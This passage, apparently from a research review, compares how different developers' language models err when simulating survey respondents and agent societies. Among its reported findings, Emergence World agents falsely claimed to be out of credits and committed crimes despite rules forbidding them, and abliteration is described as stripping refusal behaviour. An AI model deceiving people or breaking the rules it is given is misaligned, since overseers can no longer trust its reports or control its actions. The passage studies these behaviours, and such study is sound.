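Four questions on four unrelated subjects are weak evidence, however, that errors are unpredictable. A model might consistently err in one direction on religion and in another on trust, and one question per subject could not reveal this. Lam and colleagues used more questions on fewer subjects in their Singapore simulation. GPT-5.4's average answers were off by about 0.4 standard deviations across 27 questions, and the largest errors were all about immigration: whether immigrants fill important jobs, whether they strengthen cultural diversity and whether they should receive asylum. This suggests that the size of a model's error may be somewhat predictable within a subject.

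Some leans also recur across subjects. In *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025), three models simulated answers to nine questions from the 2020 American National Election Studies, and all three leaned on average toward the more socially desirable answer. The exaggeration of political differences that Chen and colleagues found spanned subjects as different as confidence in banks and gender roles.

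*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) found a similar regularity in the advice that Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.4 gave on ten personal dilemmas. The advice was more individualist overall than survey data from ten countries, with the largest gap for Nigeria. It was less individualist than the survey data only for Japan. But the lean was stronger in dilemmas about marriage and gender roles and reversed in dilemmas about authority at work, so a single correction would still make some answers worse.

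These recurring leans are also unlikely to be house effects, because competing developers' models share them. Claude's individualist lean was almost identical to GPT-5.4's, and Gemini's was about a third of a standard deviation smaller. Most of this lean is therefore part of the shared error.

The Taiwanese digital twins show how much accuracy can depend on the question. Ku and colleagues compared three language models (OpenAI's gpt-oss, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and Google's Gemma3) with a random forest, a standard statistical method, trained on about 960 real respondents at a time. The table gives the share of answers that the random forest predicted exactly and the average share for the three language models.

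| Subject | Language models | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Which party best improves welfare | 67.2% | 66.3% |
| Trust in institutions | 60.4% | 64.4% |
| Economic outlook | 44.4% | 51.6% |
| Liking for a presidential candidate | 24.7% | 33.4% |
| Independence or unification with China | 23.3% | 56.1% |

Ku and colleagues attribute the ranking to how closely each attitude follows party loyalty. The answer format also matters, because the last two questions used scales from 0 to 10, which make an exact match harder. That probably explains much of the result for the candidate, where the random forest also did badly, but it can't explain the result for sovereignty, where the random forest was right more than twice as often as the language models.

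The three models' accuracy usually differed by no more than about eight points on each subject, much less than the 44 points between the easiest subject and the hardest. Much of the variation in accuracy therefore comes from the questions rather than from which developer's model answers them. But equally accurate models could still lean in different directions. Two models could each predict 23 percent of respondents correctly, with one placing the rest too close to independence and the other too close to unification.

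### From one version to the next

A model's lean can also change because its developer changes the model, which is called version drift. The most detailed record is *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025), which put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models almost every day from July 23 to November 12, 2024. These were 573 questions, each asked in 22 ways, sometimes with an added phrase such as "I am a Democrat."

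Eight of the models had no internet access, so news could not directly change their answers. Cen and colleagues converted every answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how far each day's answer was from that model's average answer to the same question. They found lasting jumps on September 3, September 24 and October 2.

Only the October jump has a clear explanation. The researchers had requested "GPT-4o" without specifying a date, and OpenAI switched that name from the May version to the August version. The September 3 jump appeared in several Claude and GPT models at once, mainly on questions about predictions and exit polls. Two companies are unlikely to have updated their models on the same day, so the cause may be how the researchers sent or processed the questions. The Perplexity model in the study also changed that day.

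Specifying a dated version did not prevent the jumps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers changed in September, although the researchers had requested its June 20 version throughout. The changes were mostly small differences in wording. When asked to predict the vote by gender, the model had typically begun by saying that accurate prediction was impossible, but after September 3 it typically began with an apology.

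Answers also varied from day to day between the jumps, even though the researchers had set the temperature to zero, which minimizes randomness in a model's choice of words. Gemini 1.0 Pro varied more than Claude 3 Haiku. Cen and colleagues could not identify the cause, but *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* notes that how a company groups requests, or a change of hardware, can slightly alter answers even at this setting.

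The study shows that models change without notice, but it does not show how many points a simulated poll would move. None of the models was playing a persona, and a model's wording can change without changing a survey percentage. ChatGPT's warmer ratings in July 2023 are more direct evidence that simulated respondents can change too.

An unannounced model update in the middle of a study can look like a change in public opinion. Suppose real support for a policy stays at 50 percent, and a model overestimates it by four points, giving 54. After the update, the model underestimates it by one point, giving 49, so support appears to fall by five points. A researcher who had measured the old lean and kept subtracting it would report 45 percent, turning a one-point error into a five-point error. In a simulated experiment, if the control group answers before the update and the treatment group answers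 after it, the apparent treatment effect will include the change in lean.

Announced releases can also make a difference. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Probable but Not Valid*, had 47 text-generating models answer a 68-question workplace survey as 100 real Lithuanian employees. They scored each model from 0 to 1 on how well its answers reproduced those of 263 employees, including the distribution of answers to each question and the correlations between questions. The 100 employees' own answers scored 0.89, and the best model scored 0.81.

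They also compared successive releases in ten product lines. The newest release scored lower than its predecessor from an earlier audit in eight lines, and in five of these the drop was larger than chance would explain. No line improved by more than chance. Here are five of the ten:

| Product line | Releases | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 4.7, 4.8, 5.5 | 0.79, 0.74, 0.61 |
| Claude Sonnet | 4.6, 5, 5.5 | 0.59, 0.74, 0.73 |
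| OpenAI flagship | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.61, 0.61, 0.51 |
| Gemini Flash | 3, 3.5, 3.6, 3.8 | 0.70, 0.74, 0.64, 0.71 |
| GLM | 5.1, 5.2, 5.3 | 0.71, 0.64, 0.70 |

Claude Opus's score changed by 0.18 over three releases, nearly as much as the 0.22 gap between the best and worst scores among the newest releases of all ten product lines. So knowing the product line did not help much in predicting the next score.

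The individual drops need some caution because one component of the score, an indirect link between attitudes, engagement and performance, is very noisy with only 100 respondents. Without that component, the latest drop for Claude Opus shrinks from 0.13 to 0.02, while the OpenAI flagship's stays at 0.10. Three of the ten model lines also changed size class between releases. Because the score measures overall similarity to people, a model's lean could reverse without changing the score.

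Some updates change almost none of a model's answers. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also tested 14 decision models, a new type that returns a probability for every point on a rating scale instead of writing text. Between Decider v1 27B and its successor, Decider v1.1 27B, 98 percent of the rounded answers stayed the same.

### Why models lean differently

Developers first train a model to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, mostly from the internet. The result, called a base model, reproduces the patterns of that text, including its prejudices and falsehoods. Different collections should therefore produce different leans, but the effect of the text is hard to isolate because developers' models differ in many other ways. Qwen3.5 correctly predicted 52.1 percent of the Taiwanese answers, while Gemma3, a model of the same size, predicted 47.6 percent. Ku and colleagues think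 Qwen3.5's Chinese training text is the likely reason, but they did not test this separately.

Alignment training comes next. Developers show the model examples of instructions with good responses, including polite refusals of unsafe requests. Then they have evaluators, usually people, choose between the model's answers, and train the model toward the preferred ones. This makes the model more useful as an assistant but also moves it toward the evaluators' values.

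An assistant should avoid prejudiced statements, but a simulated sample of the public needs to include people who would make them. Lyman, Hepner and colleagues (2025) examined this conflict in *Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research*, using six open models, each with and without alignment training. Four members of the team also co-wrote *Out of One, Many*.

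Lyman and colleagues first tested whether each model would adopt a persona and give opinions consistent with it, without refusing or adding moral commentary. They then repeated and extended some of the original silicon-sampling work. Alignment training changed how models followed instructions, whether they completed the task and what opinions they expressed. The researchers concluded that these changes were predictable, but that neither aligned nor unaligned models were better for every purpose.

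The trade-offs come from alignment training. Earlier research found that it makes models better at playing an assigned persona but makes their answers less varied, which adds to variance compression. It also makes a model's probabilities a poorer guide to how often an answer occurs in the training text, although less so in larger models. This matters to researchers who record probabilities instead of sampling answers. Models also refuse more often for some personas than for others, and even mentioning the sports team a person supports can affect whether the model answers.

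Newer results also show that alignment training matters, but its effect varies between model families. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) repeated, with language models, survey experiments in which respondents judge descriptions of people whose traits vary. In one experiment about the US labor market, a college degree had a strong effect on human respondents (a regression coefficient of 1.09). The coefficient was close to zero for the base versions of Mistral and Llama models, and between 1.05 and 1.82 for the aligned versions. Qwen's base models already had coefficients of about 0.75, so alignment training added much less.

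The same training could also introduce a lean. Human respondents treated men and women about equally, but all three aligned Mistral and Llama models rated men slightly lower, although their base versions had not.

Ku and colleagues removed safety training from finished models using abliteration, a technique that finds the internal pattern associated with refusing a request and deletes it.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Spread before | Spread after |
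|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | 51.3% | 45.2% | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Qwen3.5 | 52.1% | 52.0% | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Gemma3 | 47.6% | 45.4% | 0.67 | 0.45 |

The spread is the standard deviation of the simulated answers divided by that of the real ones, so a value of 1 means they vary equally. Abliteration made gpt-oss's answers less accurate but slightly more varied, and Gemma3's much less varied. On sovereignty, gpt-oss's accuracy fell from 28.2 to 18.6 percent, while Gemma3's rose from 12.0 to 18.5 percent. These results don't contradict Lyman and colleagues, because abliteration removes only part of what alignment training does and may damage a model in other ways. But they make it risky to apply one correction for "safety training" to every developer's models.

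Changing the prompt's language can also move models in different directions. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* found that switching from English to users' native languages made Claude's advice more collectivist and Gemini's more individualist, but hardly changed GPT-5.4's. A gap between two developers in English could therefore widen or disappear in another language. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an earlier audit using the Lithuanian workplace survey, reported that switching between Lithuanian and English moved simulated answers by an average of 0.26 scale points per question.

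The answer format affects results, as does the order of the options. OpenAI offers GPT-6 Luna both as an ordinary text generator and as a decision model. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found that both versions agreed with statements more than people did, the text generator by 0.53 human standard deviations and the decision model by 1.48. The prompts also differed somewhat, so the format may not account for the whole gap.

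A constant tendency to agree can produce errors that change direction with the wording. A model that agrees too readily will look too favorable to change when the statement is "I welcome new ideas" and too hostile to it when the statement is "I usually resist new ideas." Microsoft-Decision-1 was an extreme case of difficulty with negatively worded statements. On "I usually resist new ideas," which comes from the real survey, employees averaged 1.86 out of 5 and the model averaged 3.86. Its answers to positively worded statements were much closer to the employees' answers, so a test that used only such statements would have missed the problem.

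## Model-specific behavior in simulated societies and games

Agents in a simulated society react to what other agents have done, so a bias in the underlying model can compound in a way it can't in a simulated survey, where respondents don't affect one another. Researchers use such societies to study repeated games, whole economies and opinion on social media, according to *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026). A few researchers have run the same society on several developers' models. In one case, the results ranged from a town that spent two weeks passing laws to one where every agent died within four days.

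### How an agent society works

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that agents in classic agent-based models followed hand-coded rules and exchanged abstract information. An agent might copy its neighbor's opinion, for example, or move if too few neighbors resembled it. The researcher wrote these rules and so knew exactly what they were. When a language model chooses the actions, much of the rule comes from the developer's training, and the researcher can only infer it from what the agents do.

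Each agent consists of a model, a role or strategy, and a record of past events. On each agent's turn, a program sends the model the rules, the agent's role and record, and other agents' recent actions. The model replies with an action, such as giving away money or casting a vote. The program carries out the action, updates the records and moves on to the next agent. After many turns, the researcher measures something about the group, such as its total wealth or how many agents survived.

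### The Donor Game

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) was one of the early comparisons between developers, and the models it tested are now several generations old. In its Donor Game, 12 agents each start with 10 units of a resource. In every round, the program pairs them at random and makes one agent in each pair the donor. The recipient gets double what the donor gives up. If a donor with 10 units gives 4 to a recipient with 10, the donor ends up with 6 and the recipient with 18, so the pair gains 4 units in total but the donor loses 4.

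Everyone ends up with more if everyone gives, but each agent does better by keeping its own units. Agents never meet the same partner twice, so a recipient cannot repay a donor directly, and giving benefits the donor only through its reputation. Each donor sees the share of resources that the recipient gave away in the previous round, the share that the recipient's partner had given in the round before that, and so on for up to three rounds.

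Vallinder and Hughes simulated ten generations of agents five times for each model, with all agents in a run using the same one. After 12 rounds, the richer half of each generation survived. Six new agents then read the survivors' strategies, wrote their own and joined them in the next generation. Average wealth rose across generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, changed little with Gemini 1.5 Flash and fell slightly with GPT-4o.

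Claude's average combines three runs in which cooperation developed with two in which it never did. In the first generation, agents gave away an average of 44 and 47 percent of their resources in the two failed runs, compared with 50, 53 and 54 percent in the three successful ones. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that cooperation fails to develop in a society that starts below some threshold. That is plausible, but if the starting level made no difference, the two failed runs would still have the lowest starting levels one time in ten.

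The models ranked the same when recipients got 1.5 or 3 times the donation instead of double. Claude's cooperation still grew, Gemini's changed little and GPT-4o's declined. Limiting what donors knew had more effect than changing the payoffs. When donors saw only the recipient's last donation, Claude improved less and Gemini's small gains disappeared. Vallinder and Hughes did not test a wide range of prompts, so a different description of the game might change the ranking.

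Another version of the game let donors punish recipients by spending some units to destroy twice as many of theirs. Compared with the original game, average wealth rose with Claude, fell substantially with Gemini and barely changed with GPT-4o. Gemini agents punished in 14 percent of encounters, while Claude agents almost never did. Comparing the two versions would cancel out a model's bias only if the bias were the same in both, and here the effect of allowing punishment changed sign between Claude and Gemini. A researcher who used only one of these two models would have concluded that punishment makes a society richer or poorer depending on which one they chose.

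### Why interaction can enlarge a small difference

Suppose a group cooperates until someone defects, after which cooperation never returns. If cooperation survives each round with probability 0.99 under one model and 0.95 under another, the models differ by only 4 percentage points per round. But the chance that cooperation survives 50 rounds is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 percent, under the first model and 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 percent, under the second, a difference of about 53 percentage points.

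This result depends on breakdowns being permanent. If a group that has stopped cooperating starts again with probability r in each round, and cooperation breaks down with probability b, then in the long run it cooperates in

r / (r + b)

of all rounds. With r = 0.5, that is 98 percent when b is 0.01 and 91 percent when b is 0.05. The gap is now only 7 points. How far a small difference grows therefore depends on how agents respond after something goes wrong, which may also vary by model.

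Interaction can produce a group preference that no individual agent started with. *Modelling cultural evolution* (2026) describes the classic example, Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Each resident is content to be in the minority as long as some neighbors belong to the same group, but the town can end up segregated because one resident's move can cause others to move.

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had pairs of language-model agents each choose a letter. Agents gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. They remembered their last five interactions but were not told that they belonged to a larger population. Populations of 24 agents still settled on a single letter, and the letters they favored differed by model.

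In one version, agents chose between only two letters, Q and M. Agents using Meta's Llama 3.1 70B chose M 50.8 percent of the time in their first interaction, which is indistinguishable from chance even after 10,000 trials. They chose it 48.7 percent of the time in the second interaction and 56.3 percent in the third. Agents usually repeated a letter that had just worked, so the early lean toward M reinforced itself until the population adopted it. Testing the agents one at a time, as in a survey, would have shown no lean.

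Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used the other letter. The share of these agents needed to overturn an established convention ranged from 2 to 67 percent, depending on the model and the letter. Similar experiments with people support a threshold of about 25 percent. Both extremes came from Meta models, 2 percent for Llama 3 and 67 percent for Llama 2, so knowing the developer would not have helped to predict the threshold. The comparison is imperfect because the Llama 3 population was twice as large and its agents had shorter memories.

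### Strategic styles in the prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In the usual version, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. In a single round, defecting earns more points whatever the other player does, but in a repeated game the other player may retaliate.

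In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) entered models in tournaments against ten hand-coded strategies, such as "tit for tat," which copies the opponent's last move. Most tournaments began with 24 agents, two of each kind. In each of five phases, every agent played every other, and then the more successful kinds gained copies at the expense of the less successful. The researchers varied the chance that a match would end after each round, which determines how much there is to gain from building trust.

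| Chance of ending after each round | Cooperation, GPT-4o mini | Cooperation, Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87.6% | 85.2% |
| 25% | 87.1% | 76.8% |
| 75% | 95.7% | 2.2% |

When a match had a 10 percent chance of ending after each round, Gemini and GPT-4o mini looked interchangeable. When the chance was 75 percent, and a match lasted 1.3 rounds on average, Gemini almost always defected and GPT-4o mini almost never did. Gemini grew from 2 of the 24 agents to 16, and GPT-4o mini died out. The difference between developers' models may therefore change greatly with the rules of the game.

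Another tournament added Claude 3 Haiku to these two models, and the only other kinds of player were a Bayesian strategy and a random player. All three models cooperated in 93 to 96 percent of moves. But after cooperating with an opponent that defected, Claude cooperated again in the next round 63 percent of the time, GPT-4o mini 47 percent and Gemini 9 percent. These recovery rates determine whether one defection ends cooperation for good, and they can't be inferred from the overall cooperation rates.

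Payne and Alloui-Cros call these patterns "strategic fingerprints" and describe Google's models as ruthless, OpenAI's as cooperative and Anthropic's as forgiving. The differences are large, but there was only one tournament for each set of conditions, with one model from each developer, so the styles may be specific to those models rather than shared by all of a developer's models.

### Whether a style belongs to the developer

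Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, ran a much larger test, with 25 models from seven developers playing 38 games. The models were fairly similar at coordinating and competing, but in games that reward cooperation, their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Affonso reports that a model's developer predicted its cooperation better than its size, generation or reasoning ability did.

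But in the newer models, Google's agents cooperated more than OpenAI's, reversing the earlier order. Cooperation fell from 50.3 percent with GPT-4o Mini to 6.3 percent with GPT-5 Mini, and rose from 8.3 percent with Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 percent with Gemini 3 Flash.

Anthropic's models provide the strongest evidence for a developer effect. Nine of the larger models played only against fixed strategies, so they faced the same kinds of opponents. The four Claude models each cooperated between 69.0 and 71.5 percent of the time, while none of the three OpenAI and two Google models exceeded 57 percent. If the developer labels were shuffled at random, the chance that the four most cooperative models would all be labeled Anthropic is 1 in 126. However, the four Claude models came from two consecutive releases, and each model played each opponent only once per game.

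Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smaller model, cooperated only about 39 percent of the time. The 30-point gap may not be entirely due to the model, because Haiku also played against other language models, including ones that nearly always defected. In a separate analysis of the models' written reasoning, Affonso found that models from the same developer resembled one another more than models from different developers, but this pattern disappeared when he excluded Anthropic's models.

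He randomized the labels and order of the choices, which rules out a simple preference for the first option. He had also planned to vary the cover story, the stated goal and the agents' personalities, but did not do so at scale. So it is unclear how much of the gap would remain if the same game were presented as, for example, a business negotiation.

### Simulated foreign-policy crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had models play the leaders of two nuclear powers. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The actions ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored them on a scale where 450 marks the use of tactical nuclear weapons, 850 a threat of strategic strikes and 1,000 all-out nuclear war. The models saw verbal descriptions of the actions but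 not the scores.

GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games in total. These are the results of the 18 games between different models.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

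GPT-5.2's median peak on the scale was 175, which is nuclear posturing, in games without a deadline and 900 in games with one. Claude's was around 850 in both conditions. In a study with only open-ended crises, GPT-5.2 would have appeared far more restrained than Claude. The deadline may not fully explain the change, since the scenarios also differed, and the number of games is small.

Payne sees striking parallels between the models' behavior in the nuclear crises and their styles in the earlier tournaments, but the evidence is mixed. OpenAI's model became more cooperative when the prisoner's dilemma was likely to end sooner, whereas a deadline made GPT-5.2, the OpenAI model in the nuclear crises, far more aggressive. These results don't contradict each other, because both the models and the games differ, but a label such as "cooperative" would have been a poor predictor of GPT-5.2's behavior.

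In 21 games, none of the three models ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. Payne's games don't show whether human leaders would have conceded, because no people played them. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) cites an earlier comparison by Lamparth and colleagues, who gave US-China crisis scenarios to language models and to national security experts. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes in the scenario significantly affected their responses.

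### Long-running and mixed societies

The virtual town mentioned at the start of this section comes from *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), a simulation by the company Emergence AI with ten agents, more than 40 locations and over 120 possible actions. Each agent had a role, such as engineer or conflict mediator, and kept a record of events, a diary and notes on its relationships. Agents needed resources to stay alive. At the town hall they could propose laws, which passed with 70 percent of the vote. The rules they received prohibited theft, violence and arson.

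Four towns each ran on a single model, and a fifth mixed all four models. Everything else was the same at the start. This is how the towns stood after 15 days:

| Model | Agents alive | Voting | Crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 332 votes, 98% in favor | None |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Moderate | Rose throughout |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | Little | Rose quickly until all had died |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | None | Very little |
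| Mixed | 3 | Most votes of any town | Rose quickly, then leveled off |

The ranking of the towns depends on the outcome measured. The Claude town had no crime but the most confirmed deception. Its agents were caught falsely claiming to have run out of credits 18 times, compared with three times in the Gemini town. The agents in the GPT-5-mini town all died, and that town was peaceful mainly because they did so little.

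A model's behavior may depend on its neighbors. Grok agents committed crimes in 4.6 percent of their actions when living with other Grok agents, but in 0.4 percent in the mixed town. Gemini's rate fell from 5.3 to 4.2 percent, and Claude's rose from zero to 0.04 percent. Akkil and colleagues suggest that agents adopt the norms of the population around them.

These results come from small samples. The mixed town had only three Grok agents, and one of them committed nine of their ten crimes. The all-Grok town collapsed within four days, so its crime rate covers only a short, desperate period. Differences among agents running on the same model were just as striking. Two Gemini agents committed 216 of the mixed town's 237 crimes, while the third committed three. Their roles or early chance events may have mattered as much as the model.

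Separating these influences would require many mixed towns in which the models rotate through the roles, as Roytburg and Ippolito did with the personas in their simulated social network. Akkil and colleagues report a consistent overall pattern across several runs of each type of town, but they give detailed figures for only one run of each. They also used the developers' cheaper models and caution that flagship models might behave differently.

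### Comparing simulated players with people

Emergence World has no human version for comparison, but many experiments have had people play simple games. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compared people with several models in two conditions. People cooperated in 56.1 percent of decisions when they kept the same partner and 28.5 percent when partners were shuffled, presumably because they had less reason to build trust with a stranger. Alibaba's Qwen cooperated every time in both conditions. Gemma's cooperation fell the most of any model, from 93 to 88 percent. Microsoft's Phi, unlike people, cooperated more when partners were shuffled, rising from 28 to 50 percent.

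Phi's average across the two conditions is not far from the human one, which shows why a match on the overall cooperation rate is weak evidence that a model behaves like people. An overall rate can also hide differences at the end of a game. In the last of ten rounds, when retaliation is no longer possible, people typically cooperate 10 to 20 percent of the time, according to the research that Affonso cites. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57 percent of the time in that round. Gemini 3 Pro never cooperated in it, after cooperating 87 percent of the time in the first round.

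Agents running on the same model also tend to be too similar to each other, the social equivalent of variance compression. *Same Method, Different Task* (2026) sorted agents by how they played a cooperation game. For Claude, Llama and Amazon's Nova, between 92 and 100 percent of each model's agents were the same type, which withdraws cooperation under certain conditions. Varied personas, which these agents did not have, might have made them more diverse. But human groups usually include some people who never contribute and some who always do, and a simulated society without them may be unusually stable or fragile.

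### What a single-model society can support

A simulation run on one model can show that an outcome is possible under a given set of rules. It can also refute a general claim. Vallinder and Hughes say their results disprove the idea that language models are universally capable of evolving human-like cooperation, and a few failures are enough to do that. A single-model simulation can also suggest hypotheses to test on people, such as a threshold of initial generosity below which cooperation collapses.

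A simulation run on a single model cannot show what a society would do, or even what a society of AI agents would do. The punishment experiment shows the risk in the most tempting use of such simulations, comparing two policies and recommending the one that works better. Lab experiments have found that punishment can help people sustain cooperation, so Claude's result was in the right direction in this case and Gemini's was not. Without the human experiments, a researcher could not have known which result to trust.

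Even a claim about one model needs many runs of the whole society, because agents in the same run influence each other and are not independent evidence. Claude succeeded in three of five runs of the Donor Game, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 15 to 95 percent. If it had succeeded in 30 of 50 runs, the range would be 45 to 74 percent. Vallinder and Hughes paid $10.21 for each Claude run, so 50 runs would have cost about $510.

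## Errors that models share and what averaging can remove

Averaging a simulation's results across several developers' models protects against any one company's lean only if the models make different mistakes, and they often make the same ones. The choice of developer may therefore matter much less than the error that all the models share.

### How often models are wrong together

Two good models will both answer most test questions correctly, so their agreement is more informative when both are wrong. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined these cases on two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models and three wrong options per question, pairs of models chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On the other, with 349 models, they chose the same wrong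 option 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent at random.

Coming from the same company raised agreement by only about 2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even across companies. Perhaps better models no longer make idiosyncratic errors, and their remaining errors are ones that the available text makes likely.

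The pattern also holds for forecasts. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Among human forecasters, such correlations are typically 0.1 to 0.3.

For open-ended writing, the evidence is more disputed. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that different models give very similar answers to prompts with no right answer. But according to *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), much of the similarity comes from responding to the same prompt. Between 20 and 32 percent of answer pairs that expressed different ideas passed the original study's threshold for similarity. The original study's pairs passed it two to three times as often, so the critique leaves open whether the hivemind is real. Simulated surveys need the same caution, since two models may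 agree only because their answer is correct for that persona. Comparing the models' errors avoids this problem.

Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, compared the errors of 16 models from six developers on 961 questions from seven survey programs. In the main test, most of the models received a description of the whole population, not of individual people, and estimated what percentage chose each answer. The errors of GPT and Claude models of similar accuracy correlated at 0.68 to 0.81. When the most accurate model, Claude Fable 5.2, missed by more than five points, the second most accurate, GPT-6 Astra, missed in the same direction 93 percent of the time.

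### Thirty-seven models answer one workplace survey

The Lithuanian workplace survey allows a closer look at the developer's role because *Plausible but Not Valid* covers 37 models, including five or six each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. As in Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's later test, the models answered as 100 real employees. Each profile listed 11 facts, such as age, job level and how relevant recent changes at work were to the employee.

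The similarity score compares the models' answers with those of all 263 employees. It is a weighted average of five parts, in which D and C count for a quarter each, R and M for a fifth each, and G for a tenth:

- D measures how closely the distribution of answers to each question matches the real one.
- C measures whether the same pairs of questions go together as among real employees.
- R measures whether answers to related questions are as consistent as real ones, neither more nor less.
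- M concerns an indirect link. Employees who welcome change tend to be more engaged, and engaged employees rate their own performance higher. The strength of this link is 0.16 among real employees, and M falls to zero if the model's figure is off by 0.5 or more.
- G measures whether differences between groups, such as managers and other staff, have the right direction and size.

| | Same 100 people's real answers | Statistical baseline | Best model | Average of all models |
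|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| C | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| R | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| M | 0.71 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| G | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| Score | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.56 |

The baseline is a Gaussian copula, a statistical method that estimates how often people choose each answer and which answers go together, then generates artificial questionnaires with the same properties. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė built it from the other 163 employees. It tied with the best model, MiniMax-M3 from the Chinese company MiniMax, and beat the other 36. The baseline was fitted to real answers, which the models lacked, but it used no data on the 100 people it was simulating. The tie also depends on the weights, since the best model led by 0.80 to 0.70 when M and G were weighted at 0.30 each.

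The score is also a lenient measure. A simple classifier could tell every model's questionnaires, including MiniMax-M3's, from real ones almost perfectly. When the researchers used simulated answers to predict real employees' performance ratings, 20 of the 37 models did worse than guessing the average. Memorization does not explain the scores, since no model could recite more than 4.7 percent of the questions.

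To see how much the developer matters, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė scored the models against one another, using one model's answers in place of the employees'. Pairs from the same developer averaged 0.77 and pairs from different developers 0.73. When the researchers grouped models by similarity, most fell into one large cluster that included models from all the major companies. The five outside it were two small OpenAI models and one each from Meta, Amazon and Mistral, and none was among the most accurate at matching the employees' answers.

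These figures support the view that developers matter little, but they are weaker evidence that models share an error. The typical model scored 0.71 against real employees, so models resembled one another barely more than they resembled people. An overall score also combines many kinds of error, some of which can be separated using the audit's figures on how models use the answer scale.

All 37 models shared some of these errors, choosing the ends of the scale less often than people did and the midpoint more often. The tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content varied across models. The table shows this tendency relative to the employees, in human standard deviations, averaged across each developer's models.

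| Developer | Models | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 6 | −0.31 | −0.54 to −0.13 |
| Google | 6 | +0.36 | −0.03 to +0.91 |
| xAI | 5 | +0.38 | +0.27 to +0.54 |
| OpenAI | 5 | +0.51 | +0.07 to +0.89 |
| All 37 models | 37 | +0.24 | −0.54 to +1.26 |

In a persona survey with a human benchmark, all six Claude models agreed less readily than people did, while 29 of the other 31 models agreed more readily. This looks like a real house effect, but it comes from only one survey, some of the Claude models are successive releases of the same product, and this was one of several measures that might have shown a pattern. Still, the result shows how a developer effect can exist without appearing in an overall similarity score.

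### Simulated people who like too much

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Not-quite-human tastes*, used one model each from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Anthropic, all now several generations old. The models answered as 9,249 participants in an American arts survey and said whether they liked each of 17 music genres. They did this 30 times per person. Real participants liked 24 percent of the genres on average, while the simulated participants liked 40 to 46 percent. The middle columns show the errors in percentage points.

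| Genre | Real people who like it | OpenAI | DeepSeek | Anthropic | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 43.6% | +33.6 | +30.1 | +32.9 | +32.2 |
| Folk | 18.8% | +63.6 | +42.1 | +26.5 | +44.1 |
| Jazz | 27.7% | +37.1 | +29.5 | +3.9 | +23.5 |
| Electronic | 15.2% | −4.2 | +0.4 | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Latin | 17.8% | −5.4 | −7.5 | −6.5 | −6.5 |
| All 17 genres | 24.2% | +21.7 | +22.0 | +15.6 | +19.8 |

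Across all the genres, the shared error is 19.8 points, and the models depart from it by only +2.0, +2.2 and −4.2 points. The departures are much larger for some genres. Anthropic's model was nearly right about jazz, while OpenAI's was off by 37 points. With one model per developer, these differences may come from the individual models rather than the companies, although a Claude model again gave the fewest yes answers, which hints at a company effect.

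The simulation also misrepresented which genres tend to appeal to the same people. Its pattern of overlap between genres was almost unrelated to the pattern in the real survey, with a correlation of 0.06.

### Why models share errors

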